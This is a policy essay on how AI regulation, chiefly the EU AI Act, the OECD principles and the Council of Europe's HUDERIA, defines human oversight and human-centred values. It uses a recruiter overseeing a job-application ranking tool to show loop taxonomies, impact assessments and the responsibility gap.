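# Human oversight and human-centred values as requirements in AI policy

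## What do policies ask for when they require human oversight and human-centred values?

Government policies on artificial intelligence (AI) require human oversight and human-centred values. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can disregard, reverse or stop what it does. Human-centred values are those the policies require AI systems to respect, such as dignity, autonomy, equality, fairness and privacy. Both requirements appear in ethics guidelines, in international texts such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and in binding law. The fullest legal version is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which are classified by their use, such as in hiring or credit.

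The European wording goes back to 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists them as human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines were not binding, but the Commission endorsed them the same day, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) tied them to values already in the EU treaties, including human dignity, freedom, democracy and equality. EU legislators adopted the idea in the AI Act. In the sixth recital of its preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Recital 6*, they wrote that AI should be "a human-centric technology"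 and a tool for people. They amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) repeats the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

Human-centred values state what a system must respect, and human oversight is one means of ensuring that it does. A company can protect privacy without anyone watching the system, by collecting less data, and an attentive overseer can approve a discriminatory result because she shares the prejudice behind it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, treats oversight as a means of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission had already treated oversight as partly replaceable in 2019, when it wrote that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

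In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) found three ways in the literature that a person's involvement might make a system's results fairer. A person may notice and correct bias, as when police officers review a system's analysis of airline passengers before deciding whom to investigate. A person can also answer for the outcome, which software cannot do because it has no legal personality. And a person can bring empathy, as when a teacher talks to a failing student and learns of an undiagnosed disability that a fixed marking rule would ignore. A person may provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, someone who signs off on a decision is answerable for it even if she had no way of telling that it was wrong.

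There is some disagreement about whether oversight is only a means of reducing risk. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* derives it from respect for human autonomy, on the view that people should remain the final arbiters of how AI systems are used, even where the systems outperform them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that much of the literature takes this view but that the AI Act does not name autonomy as the purpose of oversight. If oversight exists only to reduce risk, better testing or a second piece of software might in principle replace it. No gain in accuracy would justify that replacement if people ought to have the final say for its own sake. The operative text of the Act favours the risk-reduction reading, though its preamble speaks of tools that respect "human dignity and personal autonomy".

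### A recruiter and 1,000 applications

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications for a job. It has bought a tool that scores and ranks them, and has assigned a recruiter to oversee the tool. Hiring tools of this kind are high-risk under the AI Act, and *Article 14* applies to them from 2 December 2027.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Here the software company is the provider and the hiring firm is the deployer. (A firm that built its own ranking tool and put it into service under its own name would be both.) The recruiter is the overseer, the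 person assigned to supervise the system while it is in use. She depends on both companies, because the provider decides what her screen can show her, and her employer decides how many hours she has and whether anyone objects when she overrules the tool.

Policy documents distinguish three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits to use the system, without monitoring each decision.

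With a human in the loop, the recruiter opens every application, looks at the score, and decides whether to invite or reject the applicant before any reply is sent. At two minutes each, 1,000 applications take her a little over 33 hours. That is most of a working week, and it uses up a fair part of what the firm hoped to save. The European Commission said in 2019 that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

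When the recruiter is on the loop, the tool sends 50 invitations and 950 rejections in batches over a day. She watches the batches on a screen. She can hold one back, move an applicant up the list, or stop the tool, but if she does nothing, the letters go out.

In command, she and her managers do most of their work before the tool runs. They decide whether to use it for this post, how many people it may invite, and which applications it must leave alone. Afterwards they look at totals, such as whether the tool invited men and women at similar rates. In Principle describes a similar case in which a system decides on pay rises. People at this level would check that the results as a whole stay within a set level of parity, rather than examine single decisions.

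If the recruiter falls ill that morning, everything waits for her under a human-in-the-loop arrangement. Under human-on-the-loop or human-in-command, the 1,000 people still get their answers, though under human-in-command the system stays within any limits she and her managers set beforehand.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the imagery of loops with a question close to the one about the absent recruiter. They complain that computer scientists and lawyers use "in the loop" for very different things, from an annotator who labels training data to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Their taxonomy sorts people by causal role. A person is in the loop, working as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, working as a switch, if the process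 produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

The difference is easy to miss because the two can look almost identical in an office. Baum and Laux illustrate it with a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so the recruiter's rejections go out when she clicks. At level six, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so the rejections go out at six o'clock unless she objects. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but on the causal account the person's role has changed in kind.

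Timing also matters, but review need not be immediate. If the firm holds the rejections overnight and the recruiter reviews them in the morning, she can still change each one before it takes effect, and Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring. If she reads a report every Friday on letters already sent, she can only change how the tool behaves next week. Baum and Laux add an "anticipatory" mode, in which people set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves. The European Commission calls roughly the same thing human in command, but Baum and Laux count it as a form of being on the loop. The Commission extended "on the loop" to include intervention while the system is being designed. Anyone who meets these phrases in a contract or a regulation should check what the writer meant by them.

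The answer also depends on which decision is in question. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route, but for the braking she can at most adjust the settings beforehand. The same applies to hiring. A recruiter might have to approve 50 invitations and study those applications carefully, while the other 950 applicants are rejected automatically. The firm could truthfully say that a person decided on every interview, even though no person decided anything about 95% of the applicants.

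Baum and Laux place oversight outside the process that produces a decision. They define an overseer as someone who is in a position, and whom an organisation has systematically prepared, to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. A recruiter whose click the process needs is part of that process, and if she clicks "approve" 1,000 times without judging anything, she is fully in the loop but oversees nothing. A colleague who approves nothing but understands the tool and can halt it may protect applicants better.

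The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it fits the AI Act only loosely. The Act's oversight provision also covers systems that merely advise a human decision-maker, and In Principle reads its special rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as a case of human in the loop. So the drafters evidently thought that requiring a person's confirmation could be a form of oversight. Baum and Laux can answer this objection, since they do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms and they accept that one person can hold both roles. They regard combining the roles as a hazard that designers have to manage, because someone who helps to run a process loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. This seems right, and the taxonomy remains useful despite its mismatch with the statute, because it separates whether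 a decision requires a person's involvement from whether that person can correct it.

### A person in place who cannot catch the mistake

One reason for the gap is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The European Commission's edition of the Act describes this as "automatically relying or over-relying" on what a system produces. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation frames the choice before the person has begun to think about it, and that people defer more when the material is specialised and they feel unqualified to object. When someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

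The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This suggests automation bias but does not prove it, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Only cases in which the tool is wrong can distinguish sensible trust from automation bias, so experimenters plant errors for overseers to find.

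AI agents make oversight harder for the recruiter. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little instruction along the way. An agent told to fill the post might read the applications, look up the applicants online, write to some of them and book interviews before the recruiter has looked at her screen. Baum and Laux suggest that such systems may be too fast, too opaque and too large in scale for any oversight that works by watching and reacting, and that limits set in advance may work better. They leave the case for this to later work.

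But the difficulty can arise without an agent, or even much speed. The EDPS warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes. The ranking tool might, for example, have learned to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, which pushes people who took time off to care for a child or a parent towards the bottom. In the loop, the recruiter sees one application at a time with a low score already attached, and each score looks plausible by itself. On the loop, she sees batches of letters go past but not why anyone is in them. In command, she sees totals, which reveal the pattern only if somebody thought to record career gaps and count them. Under any of the three, the firm can name its overseer, produce her training certificate and show that she had the authority to overrule the tool, even though the carers are still at the bottom of the list.

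## Which values are called human-centred, and how do they become duties?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, did much to make the phrase "human-centred values" common. In May 2019 their ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. None of them is legally binding, but a government that adheres to the text makes a political commitment to do its best to follow it. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it, according to the OECD web post *Evolving with innovation*.

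According to the post, the OECD preferred specific terms such as "human-centred values" and "fairness" to the broader "ethics", because ethics depends on values that differ between cultures. This reason is odd, since "human-centred values" also refers to values. The phrase means little without the list of values that goes with it.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

In principle 1.2 of the 2019 OECD text, headed "Human-centred values and fairness", the ministers asked for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. They named freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, data protection, equality, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights. The term "human-centred" appeared only in the heading, as a label for these values.

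When the ministers revised the text in May 2024, they lengthened the heading, which now begins "Respect for the rule of law" and also names human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy. They moved "human-centred values" into the paragraph underneath. The OECD says it expanded some headings for clarity. Menaf, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, thinks the revision was also meant to encourage respect for human-centred values by, for example, making human intervention possible. But the 2019 text already called for that, so the OECD's own explanation is probably enough. In practice, the heading now points to constitutions, treaties and courts, where people have argued for decades about what the words mean. The values hardly changed. "Autonomy" became "autonomy of individuals", perhaps because engineers also call machines autonomous, and a new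 sentence calls for action on misinformation that AI amplifies.

The OECD also changed the safeguards it asks for, and this change matters more for oversight. In 2024 it replaced the "capacity for human determination" in its 2019 text with a "capacity for human agency and oversight". The European Commission's expert group had already used "human agency and oversight" as the name of the first of its seven requirements. Determination suggests that a person settles the matter, whereas someone who oversees may leave it to the machine and step in only when something goes wrong. A firm that let its ranking tool send out rejections while a recruiter watched could hardly claim that a person had determined the outcome, but it could claim that a person had oversight. The newer wording therefore fits more ways of working and requires less human involvement in each. The ministers also widened the safeguard's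 purpose to cover misuse and unintended uses. For example, if a manager uses the ranking tool to choose which existing staff to make redundant, somebody should be able to notice and stop it.

Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, gained a paragraph on systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Under this paragraph, there should be mechanisms so that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The 2019 text called for safe systems but not for any means of stopping unsafe ones. The OECD's background notes describe these interventions as happening "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not include those words, so a program that automatically shut down a faulty system would satisfy the principle as written.

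The ministers also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had been matching 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world to the OECD's principles. After the move, the share matched to accountability rose to 32%, although no government had changed its law. If researchers measure how closely countries follow the principles by counting matching rules, their results can therefore change even when the laws do not.

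### Similar words, different priorities

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, puts individual rights first. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty, so states that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Separate articles cover dignity and individual autonomy, equality, and privacy. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state has more choice about how to deal with other companies.

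The EU also links its "human-centric" aim to fundamental rights, but it has a market aim too. The preamble to its 2026 amendments lists a better internal market and the uptake of AI alongside the protection of health, safety and rights.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the broadest list. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) lists human rights and dignity, flourishing ecosystems, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. UNESCO also advises that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Australia uses the phrase "human-centred values" more narrowly than the OECD did. The phrase names one of eight voluntary principles that the government published in 2019, and that principle covers human rights, diversity and individual autonomy. Fairness, privacy and the chance to contest a decision are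 separate principles.

Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) begin with dignity, diversity and sustainability, and rule out uses of AI that infringe constitutional rights. But they are also part of a national plan to promote growth and cope with an ageing population, and two of the seven principles are fair competition and innovation. "Human-centric" here concerns, in large part, what AI will enable people to do.

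Chinese AI policy is described as "people-centred", and on paper it gives individuals generous rights. Ethical norms that a government expert committee published in 2021 allow people to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time, or halt a system. But the binding rules on generative AI from 2023 put social order first and leave the state to decide what is good for people. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power.

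All these governments and organisations want AI to serve people, to remain under human control, and to be safe and fair. They differ on what happens when a person objects to a measure her government considers good for everyone. In Europe she can ask a court to set the measure aside because it violates her rights, but Chinese courts have no power to strike down a law on that ground.

### Autonomy in the recruitment case

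Listing a value does not oblige anyone to do anything in particular. Legislators have four main ways to turn it into a duty that an inspector or a judge can check. They can ban a practice, prescribe how companies must design their systems, require an organisation to assess the effects in advance, or give a right to the person affected. When a firm uses a tool to rank 1,000 job applications, each of these can help protect autonomy, though each protects something different.

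The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A recruitment chatbot that used hidden tricks to make applicants accept much worse terms might fall under the ban, but ordinary pressure would not, because the threshold is high.

A ban is easiest to enforce when its drafters replace the value it protects with observable facts. The European Union's legislators did this in 2026 when they banned AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, along with systems for making child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). In the preamble, the legislators justify the ban on intimate images partly by the victims' dignity and personal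 autonomy, but an official applying the ban doesn't have to define either. She asks whether the picture is realistic, whether it shows an identifiable person, and whether that person consented. The test is vaguer for systems with other purposes, such as a general image generator. For these, she must ask whether such pictures were a foreseeable and reproducible result, and whether the provider lacked "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

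Design requirements apply earlier and bind the provider. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the company that makes the ranking tool must build it so that an overseer can disregard or reverse its output. This mainly protects the recruiter's autonomy. The applicants benefit only if she uses it on their behalf. An inspector can confirm that the override function works, but would need records of its use to find out whether it makes any difference.

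An impact assessment requires the organisation that uses the tool to think about autonomy in its own setting. It might realise that applicants have no chance to explain a gap in their employment and add a box to the form, a detail a legislator would be unlikely to think of. The drawback is that the organisation is assessing its own decisions, and it has a reason to approve a tool it has already paid for.

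Finally, the law can give the applicant rights of her own. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers of systems like this one must tell people that the system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) classes this as a right of the person concerned. Other rights, to an explanation and against some automated decisions, build on it. These rights let an applicant decide for herself whether to object, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy than anything the recruiter's screen offers. But she has to make the objection herself, usually after she has been rejected and without knowing how the tool treated the other 999 people, and few rejected applicants will try.

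A firm could meet all four requirements without giving applicants any say in whether software should judge them. Someone who thinks autonomy requires that choice will find the law's version of autonomy too limited.

### The assessment under Article 27

The AI Act's version of the third route is the fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, an online copy that the European Commission maintains. Three groups of deployers must carry it out for high-risk systems: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. A public hospital that buys a tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs must therefore do the assessment, while a private firm using the same tool need not,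 unless it provides public services.

Before the hospital first uses the tool, it must put six things in writing.

1. It describes the process in which it will use the tool. Here the tool scores applications, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.
2. It gives the period and frequency of use, for instance two recruitment rounds a year for three years.
3. It names the categories of people whom the tool is likely to affect. "Applicants" would be a poor answer. Applicants with disabilities, those who trained abroad and those returning from caring for relatives may all fare differently.
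4. It sets out the specific risks of harm to those people, using what the provider has disclosed about the tool. For carers, the risk is a low score because of a career gap.
5. It describes how it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions.
6. It says what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is in charge and how people can complain. It might suspend the tool, have someone reread the rejected applications, and give applicants a named contact.

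The fifth item links oversight to values, because the hospital has to describe its overseer in the same document as the harms she is there to prevent. If the hospital writes under the fourth item that carers may be ranked at the bottom of the list, and under the fifth that the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, a reader can see that the recruiter will miss the problem.

The hospital then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. For similar uses, the hospital may rely on an earlier assessment, either its own or the provider's, but it must update the assessment if something changes. Where it has already covered a point in a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, the new assessment only has to complement the old one. The two overlap a good deal in practice. DPD en xarxa's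 *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines them, is 64 pages long.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for it on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

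Article 27 has weaknesses. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* describes the assessment as a self-assessment with no compulsory outside check, since the deployer only has to notify the authority. The article does not require the hospital to speak to nurses or applicants. It also does not forbid the hospital to go ahead if the risks are serious, although other laws might. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that the use of AI can affect others. Still, the assessment leaves a dated record of what the hospital foresaw. If carers later complain, the hospital will find it hard to claim that a risk it wrote down was a surprise, or to explain why it left out an obvious one.

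### HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a more demanding method called HUDERIA, an impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Framework Convention requires states to have some procedure for managing risks in these areas, but they are free to adopt HUDERIA, adapt it or ignore it.

The method starts with an analysis of context. The hospital looks for risk factors in the field where it will use the tool, in how the provider designed and trained the tool, and in how staff will work with it. The hospital also asks whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. If 60 nurses apply in a typical round, two people could read the applications in a day, so the assessment could end at this stage.

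The hospital next engages with the people the tool may affect. It identifies them, gives attention to those in the weakest position, and asks them what they expect to go wrong. A nurse who has returned from five years of caring for a parent may quickly mention career gaps, which the hospital's lawyers might never think of.

The hospital then rates each possible harm by how grave it would be, how many people would suffer it, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is. A harm can rate low on one of these and high on another. An unfair rejection is less grave than a wrongful arrest, and the hospital can reverse it by offering an interview, but only while the post is still open. If one provider sells the same tool to every hospital in a region, a single flaw could shut someone out of her profession.

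Under the mitigation plan, the hospital should avoid a harm if it can, then reduce it, then restore the person's position, and compensate her only if nothing better is possible. For the carers, the hospital would first have the provider remove career gaps from the scoring. If that proved impossible, a recruiter could read every application with a gap. The hospital repeats the exercise as the tool and its use change.

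HUDERIA thus includes the two steps that Article 27 most lacks, considering whether to use AI at all and consulting the people affected. But it is voluntary guidance, and the hospitals that most need it are probably the least likely to follow it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template under Article 27, which deployers can use if they want a fuller method than the article's list.

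### Are the values too vague to bind anyone?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against value lists in his article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, companies and governments had published dozens of lists, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because the profession supports them. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, owe duties to the patient, and can lose their licences for misconduct. They also have a long professional history from which to learn what good conduct looks like, and tested ways of turning principles into practice. AI developers lacked these supports or had them to a lesser degree. They could all endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it, and their agreement would hide the dispute.

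Mittelstadt's criticism is hard to answer when applied to the OECD principles. The ministers ask for safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", and almost anything a company does could fit that description. The criticism is weaker against the AI Act, which supplies some of what Mittelstadt found missing. The Act includes penalties, and the Commission is drafting a questionnaire that turns part of the principle into steps. Courts also manage well enough with other vague terms. "Reasonable care" sounds no more precise than "dignity", but judges have applied it to so many accidents that drivers and surgeons know roughly what it requires.

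Judges have begun to do the same for AI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the legislation behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance with the right to respect for private life, in part because outsiders could not check how the system worked. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, which ended the programme.

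Mittelstadt's point about a shared aim still holds. A doctor is supposed to act for the patient, but a firm uses its ranking tool to serve its own interests, and having the recruiter fill in a questionnaire doesn't change that. Courts are also slow and expensive. Civil society groups brought the SyRI case, and a single rejected applicant would rarely have the means to do the same. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed to EU institutions and to states when they apply EU law, so an applicant turned down by a private firm relies mostly on ordinary anti-discrimination statutes and data protection law. Where there is no bill of rights, as at national level in Australia, there is less law to back a voluntary promise of "human-centred values".

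### What happens when the values conflict?

The lists contain ten or more values and rarely include a rule for which one prevails when they conflict. Suppose the hospital wants to check whether its tool marks down disabled applicants. It needs to know who is disabled, which is among the most sensitive information it could hold. It then has to weigh equality, which is a reason to collect the data, against privacy, which is a reason not to. The OECD lists both values in the same sentence and describes its principles as complementary.

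Human rights law deals with such conflicts through a test of proportionality, except where a right is absolute. Nothing outweighs an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured. To restrict any other right, a public authority must show that a law allows the restriction, that the restriction serves a legitimate aim and can achieve it, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the gain justifies the loss. In EU law, the restriction must also leave the essence of the right intact.

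In 2026 the European Union's legislators banned AI systems for making intimate images without consent. In the preamble they concede that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They conclude that the interference is proportionate because of the rights the ban protects and because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented.

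The amendments also addressed the hospital's problem. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and the amendments extend this to deployers. But they may do so only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary, and under safeguards. If the hospital could test the tool just as well with invented applications, it could not ask real applicants about their health. Otherwise, it may ask some of them, but it must protect the answers and delete them afterwards. The hospital may therefore collect the data for the sake of equality, within the limits that privacy sets on how much it collects and how long it keeps it.

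How an organisation records its assessment can help or hinder this reasoning. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded researchers on such assessments, though his advice is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method for these researchers has them rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. This is sensible, because with an average the hospital could use excellent data security to offset serious discrimination and report a moderate result.

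Nobody ranks the values in advance, but a fixed ranking would probably be worse. The hospital could never test for bias against disabled people if privacy always took priority over equality, and it could demand everyone's medical records if equality always took priority. A more serious objection is that judges have no common scale for weighing a loss of privacy against a gain in equality, so two reasonable courts can reach opposite results. Under proportionality, judges must give reasons, which a higher court can then criticise. An organisation that weighs the same values in private, for its own assessment, faces no such check unless somebody challenges it.

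### Animals and the environment

"Human-centred" policy texts do mention the environment, so a further objection, that they leave out everything that is not human, is largely wrong on that point. The OECD asked for the protection of natural environments in 2019 and added "environmental sustainability" in 2024. UNESCO counts flourishing ecosystems among its four basic values. Article 1 of the AI Act, which Agenda Digitale quotes, includes environmental protection among the things the Act is meant to safeguard.

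However, environmental protection tends not to become a duty. Article 27 requires the hospital to consider harm to "natural persons and groups". The electricity and water its tool uses would count only if somebody could trace a specific harm to identifiable people, and nobody could do that for one hospital's software.

Most lists of human-centred values were written without considering animals, and the OECD principles do not mention them. In *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022), Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argue that this is a mistake because AI already affects many animals, for example through systems that help run factory farms. If an animal's suffering matters in itself, a policy that counts only effects on people leaves out most of the harm such systems can do.

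Defenders of the phrase can reply that it was meant to contrast people with machines, not to rank people above animals, and that other laws protect animals. The EU treaties recognise animals as sentient beings, and farm welfare rules apply whatever software the farmer uses. These replies answer the charge of hostility to animals, but a gap in the duties remains. Under the AI Act, a bank must assess how a credit-scoring system may affect borrowers before using it. A farmer who uses software to set how closely pigs are housed has no corresponding duty under the Act, which does not class such a system as high-risk.

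## What is the person there to do, and who answers when the check fails?

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that more than forty government policies in the United States call for human involvement in automated decisions. They find that policymakers rarely say what the person is meant to do, and argue that without a defined role, nobody can tell whether adding a person has improved anything.

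They blame a habit of thought they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering formula about what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker knows that software copes badly with unusual circumstances and that people cope with them well, so the policymaker adds a person, expecting to get the strengths of both. But automation changes the work left for the person. A recruiter who used to judge applications now watches a machine judge them, and people are bad at watching for long.

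Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the person, six of which matter most for oversight. The most familiar is correcting errors. A person may catch a plain mistake, such as a misread date, or notice that an output is sound for most people but wrong for this one. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will adjust the estimate. A person may also correct a bias that the data support but society rejects.

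A person can also keep a service running when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. She can give reasons to someone who has lost his job, so that he can decide whether to accept or contest the decision. She can treat the affected person with respect, on the view that it is degrading to let a machine make an important decision about him. She can bear responsibility. She can also slow a process down, which helps when speed causes harm. Regulators could curb high-frequency trading, for instance, by requiring a person to approve every trade.

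The other three roles are preserving the person's own job, helping users deal with the machine, and showing that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill the last role.

### One recruiter, several purposes

Suppose the recruiter with 1,000 applications must approve every reply before it goes out. She sees each score but not how the tool arrived at it, and she can overrule the tool. Spending two minutes on each reply slows the process down. She bears responsibility, at least on paper, because her name is on every approval. If the tool crashes, she can read the applications herself. She will correct some errors, such as a certificate that the tool failed to read, but she probably won't notice that it marks applicants down for career gaps. She has no reasons to give beyond the score, so if an applicant asks why he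 failed, she can only guess.

Whether a recruiter with two minutes per application and no contact with the applicants treats them with respect depends on what respect requires. On a strong view, she does, because it is enough that a human made the decision. On a weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues think may be easier to accept, a person matters because of what they do, such as hearing the applicant's side and taking his circumstances into account. The recruiter does not meet that standard, since she has too little time and no contact with the applicants.

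Suppose the firm fully explains to her how the tool reached each score but no longer lets her change the scores. She can give much better reasons for them, but she cannot correct errors. If she were there only to take the blame, she would need neither the explanation nor the power to change scores.

An inspector enforcing a rule that "a human shall oversee the tool" therefore has no good ground for passing or failing this firm. If the human is there to slow decisions down, she can check the timestamps. If the human is there to correct errors, she would have to plant some wrong scores and count how many the recruiter catches. If the human is there to give reasons, she could ask the recruiter to explain ten rejections. The firm might do well on one test and badly on another, and nothing in the rule specifies which test she should use.

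The EU AI Act at least states an aim for oversight. Crootof and colleagues, commenting on the 2021 draft, read that aim as a mixture of correcting errors and protecting dignity. But the aim includes protecting fundamental rights, which cover so much that the inspector still has to choose among them.

The purposes can also conflict. A court might keep a human judge for sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately, because a prisoner is owed reasons and respect from another person. Nobody is owed these when an air-defence system shoots down a missile, so they can't justify involving a person who makes the system less accurate. Crootof and colleagues accept that a loss of accuracy is sometimes worth it, but they want legislators to make that choice openly.

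They suggest that legislators state the human overseer's role in the rule or, failing that, require companies to declare it. A company with a well-argued declaration might face lighter scrutiny, and one that refused to declare the role might be fined. The weakness, which they concede, is that a company will be reluctant to declare that its overseer is there to absorb liability.

### The responsibility gap

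One reason to want a person in the process is the fear that otherwise nobody will be responsible for the result. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The standard example is an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. The commander did not choose the target, the programmer knew nothing about the battle, and it makes no sense to punish the weapon.

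Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They first argue that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but may not know what the button does. Someone else may have the information but lack the time or mental capacity to respond to it.

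The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to run into the street to help someone, but be unable to do it. We excuse him because his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for control.

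They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Getting the right answer is not enough. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until researchers found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The test is therefore how the system would respond if the facts were different. For the ranking tool, a tester would take a capable nurse's application, add a five-year career gap, and change nothing else. If her score collapses, the tool is responding to the gap rather than to her ability, which is what the hospital cares about.

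The reasons a system responds to need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should respond to society's traffic rules even if the person in the driver's seat wants to ignore them. Designers can also satisfy the condition by simplifying the environment in which the system operates. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash, because we can trace it back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

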